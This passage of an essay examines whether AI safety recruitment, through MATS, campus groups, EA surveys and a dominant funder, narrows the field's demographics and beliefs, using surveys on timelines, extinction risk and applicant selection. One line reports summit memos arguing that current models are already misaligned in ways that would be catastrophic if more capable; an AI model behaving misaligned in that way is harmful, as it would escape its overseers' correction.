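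The figures for cohorts 6 to 9 in MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* suggest that applicants have become more qualified, although its summary describes a slow trend towards fewer formal qualifications. The share at doctoral level rose from 20% in cohort 6 to 28% in cohort 9, while the share with a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35%. The doctoral share drops only in cohort 10, to 8%, but that cohort's figures are less believable because its percentages add up to just 75.

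The best figure on universities is still from 2020, when 61% of Open Philanthropy's respondents had studied at one of the world's 15 top-ranked institutions. Most of them had also studied a technical subject. More than half of AE Studio's respondents thought alignment should draw on more disciplines, though they expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about this.

Figures on country are scarcer. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where some researchers live with, date and socialise online with other researchers. A person from Brazil or India who moves to Berkeley adds to the number of nationalities in the field but soon lives among much the same people as the researchers already there.

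### What alignment researchers believed in 2024

About 55% of AE Studio's respondents called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative. The rest held various other views, many of which they wrote in. Berg and colleagues warned that having so few conservatives could cause problems as more of the field's work turns to policy.

Respondents largely agreed about research. They were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability, and least enthusiastic about theoretical work. But they didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment, or that existing projects covered the range of plausible approaches. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because these bring quick, measurable and prestigious results. AE Studio has a stake in this explanation because it pursues neglected approaches,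 but MATS fellows who needed publications did have an incentive to seek such results.

The survey also asked respondents to predict how the community as a whole would answer. They were very accurate about which research directions others favoured, but they got several other things wrong:

- Most did not expect AGI within five years, but they thought that their colleagues generally did.
- Most thought that alignment research and work on making AI more capable were compatible, but they expected the community to see them as opposed.
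- They overestimated how much the community valued high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much it valued hard work, collaboration and people skills.

Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases where people keep their doubts to themselves because each thinks they are alone. If members of the AI safety community do this, a retreat can give a newcomer the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist, and a student who wants to fit in will copy the view that other people seem to hold.

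Another possible explanation is that respondents judged the community correctly, but the 125 who answered were not representative of it. For example, if researchers with short timelines were too busy for surveys, the sample's timelines would be longer than the field's. Even so, most respondents disagreed with what they took to be the group's view on timelines, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that members simply adopt whatever they think the group believes.

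Berg and colleagues also found that men and women differed on basic questions, including whether alignment research requires an engineering background. With nine men for every woman, that comparison rests on about a dozen women. If the difference is real, recruiting more women would probably also make the field's beliefs more varied.

### What leaders disagreed about in 2026

The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (February 2026) is the newest survey of beliefs in AI safety. It reports the answers of 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small, invitation-only event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for people who work on existential risk.

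They disagreed widely about the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The median estimate was 25%, and the middle half of answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nine people said 70% or more. Part of this spread comes from the wording, which could have led two people with the same expectations to give quite different numbers. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, while another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

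They were closer together on timing. The survey defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. A commenter compared this with a 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, in which half of the answers for full automation ranged from about 2045 to beyond 2120. The earlier survey asked about a more demanding milestone, and AI progressed a great deal in the two years between the surveys. But those differences explain the summit's earlier dates better than they explain why its dates are so much closer together.

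Respondents were most sharply split over money and staff. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI, the danger that originally defined the field, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer. The strongest agreement in the survey was on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for which 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research when they could name up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more support.

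Attendees also wrote memos for the event, in which they disagreed about whether alignment is going well. Some thought developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour of recent models. Others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be catastrophic if the models were more capable. They also disagreed about using AI to do alignment research, which some called a strategy and others compared to building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

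Nobody at the summit gave a risk below 5%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament cited by a commenter, some experts and skilled forecasters put the risk of AI extinction below one in a million. Their absence from the summit is weak evidence of conformity, since people who believe the risk is that low have no reason to make a career of working on it.

The choice of guests is a bigger problem. One commenter said that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with one circle's ideas, given them memos by that circle's most central members, polled them, and then presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. The commenter thought this circle accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. The survey's organiser accepted that the guests were selected but thought the memos had less influence than the commenter suggested, because some had become prominent through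 attendees' votes and many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

Another commenter listed five groups outside the circle, including campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers and people close to Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented. People in the field as a whole therefore probably disagree more than those at the summit did.

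AI has gained support in the wider EA movement, but it isn't everyone's priority. The *EA Survey 2024* found that opinions about causes had spread out since 2022, after several years of being more concentrated. Only AI risk and animal welfare gained support over those two years. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that over a third of members rated climate change near the top, while a similar share thought it should get little or no funding.

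### The argument that recruitment produces conformity

The best-known version of this argument is Carla Zoe Cremer's *Objections to value-alignment between effective altruists* (2020), which draws on her five years in EA. Cremer argues that because effective altruists want to do as much good as possible with limited resources, they prefer colleagues who already agree with them, so that they waste less time arguing. But such colleagues tend to share assumptions that nobody in the group recognises as assumptions, so nobody checks them.

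Cremer thought EA's culture made this worse over time. Members admired intelligence and deferred to a few leaders they considered exceptionally clever. Anyone who questioned a fundamental belief risked looking as if they hadn't understood it. The leaders chose whom to hire and fund, and often preferred people who thought as they did. Those who felt out of place left or never joined, so the group would lose the critics it needed to notice its mistakes.

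Cremer's main statistical evidence was that 81% of respondents to the 2019 EA Survey leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results, compared with 23% of professional philosophers. She acknowledged that this could be because EAs are right, or because of who joins, what they read or groupthink. Who joins seems enough to explain most of the gap, since, as one commenter pointed out, a movement devoted to improving the world as much as possible will attract people who judge acts by their results.

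Her less formal evidence is more troubling. Some people who read the essay before publication told her that they had left EA, or never quite dared to join, for the reasons she described. Others shared her worries but kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. She didn't say how many people fell into either group, and she called for proper data on how alike members were.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe a similar process in AI safety. They argue that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In their account, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.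 A student may first read about AI risk on a forum, then later publish research there and have other members judge it.

Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group out of interest in the ethics of technology, reads *Superintelligence*, and eventually builds language models at a technology company while following safety research on the forums. The story is plausible and resembles several real careers, but it can't show how many people follow that path or how much their opinions change on the way. They also chose to describe this one community in depth without examining parallel ones such as AI ethics, so their work doesn't show whether AI safety is more closed than those communities.

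### How separate safety is from ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how closed off AI safety and AI ethics researchers are from each other. They took 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to find the 6,442 about safety or ethics. They then mapped who had written papers together and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two people in the same camp. If two camps of about equal size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be around 50%.

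The real separation is probably smaller than this suggests. Roytburg and Miller assigned authors to a camp by the keywords in their papers, so two people who write a safety paper together both move towards the safety label, even if they met by chance. Part of the 83.1% therefore comes from the method. They also found that 51% of authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, although a few shared words don't prove a serious interest in both.

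Another of their tests shows a real but more modest gap between safety and ethics researchers. They could connect 16.9% of pairs across the two groups through a chain of up to five collaborations, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the group labels at random. They also stress that the most connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the groups. But the figure was 53% with shuffled labels, so most of that dependence on a few people comes from the co-authorship network itself.

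Student outreach probably explains little of this divide. Safety and ethics researchers often have different methods, departments and funders, and many people who publish conference papers on safety were never involved with a campus group. But outreach may help to keep the two groups apart. A student who enters through an AI safety club will usually meet safety researchers first, and a club's founder may deliberately avoid sceptical professors, as Gabriel Mukobi planned to do at Stanford.

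### Why some agreement may be useful or unavoidable

One commenter replied to Cremer that longtermists are more like an interest group than a government. If they were deciding humanity's future alone, they would need to be far more diverse, but a group that argues for one neglected concern can reasonably put efficiency first. Another commenter thought that a new community should start out uniform, so that it can attract talent and agree on anything at all, and broaden later. This commenter thought it was time for EA to broaden.

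Speed matters to people who expect AGI soon. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that "three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere. Three months is about the fastest that a conference can publish a paper. Researchers who already share definitions and trust one another can skip much of that delay, but they also skip some of the scrutiny. Academics who study language complained to Transformer that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the literature.

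The field has also changed its mind, which suggests that it is open to evidence. Its leaders now want more attention for the misuse of AI by people seeking power. MATS cut back on interpretability when it decided it had too much, and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its interpretability work. However, members could also change their minds together because prominent people told them to. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to survey the same people repeatedly and check whether their views changed after new results about AI or after an influential essay.

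Other fields share some of these traits. Berg and colleagues note that a ratio of nine men to one woman is not unusual in engineering, and a commenter told Cremer that machine learning and philosophy also treat their pioneers with awe. Cremer answered that she had never thought these habits abnormal, only unsuitable for a movement with such large ambitions. If engineering is just as male, there is less reason to blame outreach for the shortage of women in AI safety, though the shortage could still harm the field's work.

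### Selecting people who already agree

The most direct evidence that a programme selects for belief comes from MATS. In 2026 it asked applicants to rank several risks from AI, then scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* compares these scores with whether applicants were on at least one mentor's list of preferred candidates.

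| Agreement with MATS's order of risks | Average score | Listed by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of applicants | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second fifth | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Middle fifth | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth fifth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

By these figures, the average score was about 69 among all applicants and about 77 among those whom mentors listed. The listed applicants agreed more with MATS before it had taught them anything.

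This doesn't prove that MATS turned people down for their opinions. For technical applicants, the main formula combined research skill, technical skill and soft skills, and did not include the ranking of risks. Applicants who knew the field well may have written better applications and also given more orthodox rankings. Some may also have guessed what MATS wanted to hear. But MATS calls the question a "cheap and effective screen" and recommends keeping it, and an internal memo argued for filtering applicants more aggressively by their commitment to the mission. If MATS follows the memo's advice, it will select more strongly for belief.

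Connections also helped. In MATS's *10.0 process & design questions*, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helped an applicant's chances more than any other type, while applicants with references from government or policy work tended to do worse. Mentors listed 15.2% of people who had applied before, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. A reference from a safety researcher can be informative about an applicant's ability, but a good physicist who knows nobody in the field can't get one.

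However, MATS could barely predict which applicants would succeed by counting the kinds of AI safety activity they had already taken part in. A randomly chosen listed applicant would have a higher count than a randomly chosen unlisted one only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is some evidence against the worry that each programme merely admits the graduates of the last one.

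People also select themselves into the field. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the review of 17 programmes, 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend, so they were probably committed already. In the *EA Survey*, 31.5% of respondents thought they probably would not have got involved if EA had neglected the causes they cared about, while 57.2% thought they probably would have.

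### Reading the same things

Courses and book giveaways could lead people to the same opinions even if they started with different ones. The best sign that opinions change after people join comes from Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, in which 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. That is about 23% of all respondents, so selection in who joins can't explain all the support these causes had.

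The survey can't show how much of the change came from reading rather than from friends, jobs or world events. It also excluded people who had left the community. In another round of the survey, Moss and Schmiess found that more engaged respondents were more supportive of longtermist causes. People may come to support those causes as they become more involved, or those who don't support them may become less involved.

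The organizers of a course such as BlueDot's could ask all participants, including those who drop out, MATS's question about risks at the start and again at the end. Comparing the scores would show whether participants' answers had moved closer together.

### Friends and respected elders

Friendship affects who gets an opportunity. Alex Altair, who was choosing members for a small research team, told Transformer that hiring someone he knew was much easier, because when a stranger applies, "now I have to vet you". David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, collected the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual venues. One was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

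There is less evidence that friendship changes what people believe about AI. The Bennington study found that students adopted the politics of classmates they admired, and Dave Banerjee described something similar after his retreat. But AE Studio's respondents held longer timelines than they thought their colleagues did, which suggests that people don't defer to their colleagues completely.

Deference may be strongest among newcomers. One reply to Cremer was that people who do the research themselves are more sceptical and consider more alternatives than those on the edge of the movement. If so, student groups are likely to pass on a simpler and more confident version of the field's beliefs than the field's researchers hold. This would also help explain why people on all sides overestimate how much agreement there is.

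### Doubters who leave

A community could come to agree without anyone being persuaded if the people who disagree leave, as in the invented fellowship where members who doubted the AI argument drifted away. Longterm Wiki summarises a Rethink Priorities survey from the winter of 2023–24 in which EA members reported falling satisfaction and growing disengagement. One complaint was that the movement put too much emphasis on AI and existential risk. We would expect this if people with other priorities were leaving.

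But the survey took place about a year after FTX collapsed, which gave members other reasons to be unhappy, and people who complain in a survey haven't yet left. The people who wrote to Cremer after leaving are direct examples, though she gave no numbers. The most useful study would use old membership lists to find people who no longer take part and ask what they believed when they stopped.

### One large funder

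Coefficient Giving has granted more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the risks of advanced AI, according to Transformer. It supports universities, individual researchers and nonprofits, and is Transformer's main funder. When one organisation pays for so much, applicants have a reason to propose what they think it wants, even if it never asks them to.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the rise of mechanistic interpretability on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Hendrycks considers that research misguided, so he is hardly a neutral judge of why it became popular. The people who told Cremer they feared losing funding are better evidence, because they were describing their own behaviour. But Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, criticised that funder's circle publicly and at length, so the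 funding doesn't always prevent criticism.

A funder can also make a field more varied, for example by paying for clubs at universities that have none. A researcher could test whether Coefficient Giving makes the field more or less varied by comparing the topics of the proposals it receives with the topics of those it funds. If the two match, applicants either guessed its preferences before applying or already shared them.

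### How far one route can change the whole field

Even a route that recruits from a very narrow group has a limited direct effect on a field's composition. Suppose that 25% of a field enters through student groups, and that 80% of these people went to elite universities. Among the other 75% of the field, 40% did. The total is:

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 20% + 30% = 50%

If the student groups' recruits were only as likely as everyone else in the field to come from an elite university, the total share from elite universities would be 40%. The groups therefore add 10 percentage points, which is their share of the field (0.25) multiplied by the 40-point difference between their recruits and the rest. Even if all their recruits came from elite universities, the total would be only 55%.

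Closing the groups would change the field's makeup less than making them recruit more widely. Suppose the field has 100 people, 25 of whom came through groups, and that 20 of those 25 and 30 of the other 75 have elite degrees. If the groups had not existed and 15 of the 25 had entered anyway, 12 of them would have elite degrees at the same 80% rate. If the 10 empty places were filled by people like the other 75, 4 of the replacements would have elite degrees. The share of the field with elite degrees would then be 46% instead of 50%.

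A higher share of people from elite universities also doesn't necessarily make the field more alike. If the share is 40%, the chance that one of two randomly chosen members went to an elite university and the other didn't is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. If the share is 50%, that chance is 50%. By this measure, the student groups make the field very slightly more mixed, even though they make it less like the general population.

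The limit is higher if group members influence everyone else in the field. Suppose they do much of the hiring and favour people like themselves, and that without them only 30% of the others would have had elite degrees. The share across the field would then be 30% without the groups' influence, so their full effect would be 20 percentage points instead of 10.

People pick up beliefs from colleagues more easily than they pick up degrees, so outreach can also affect the opinions of people it didn't recruit. Suppose a field has 100 people, 25 of them recruited through groups, and 80% of the recruits and 40% of the others hold some opinion about AI. Half the field then holds it. If the recruits persuade 10 of the 45 others who disagree, the share rises to 60%. These numbers are invented, but a survey could provide real ones by asking people how they entered the field, what they believed at the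 time and what they believe now.
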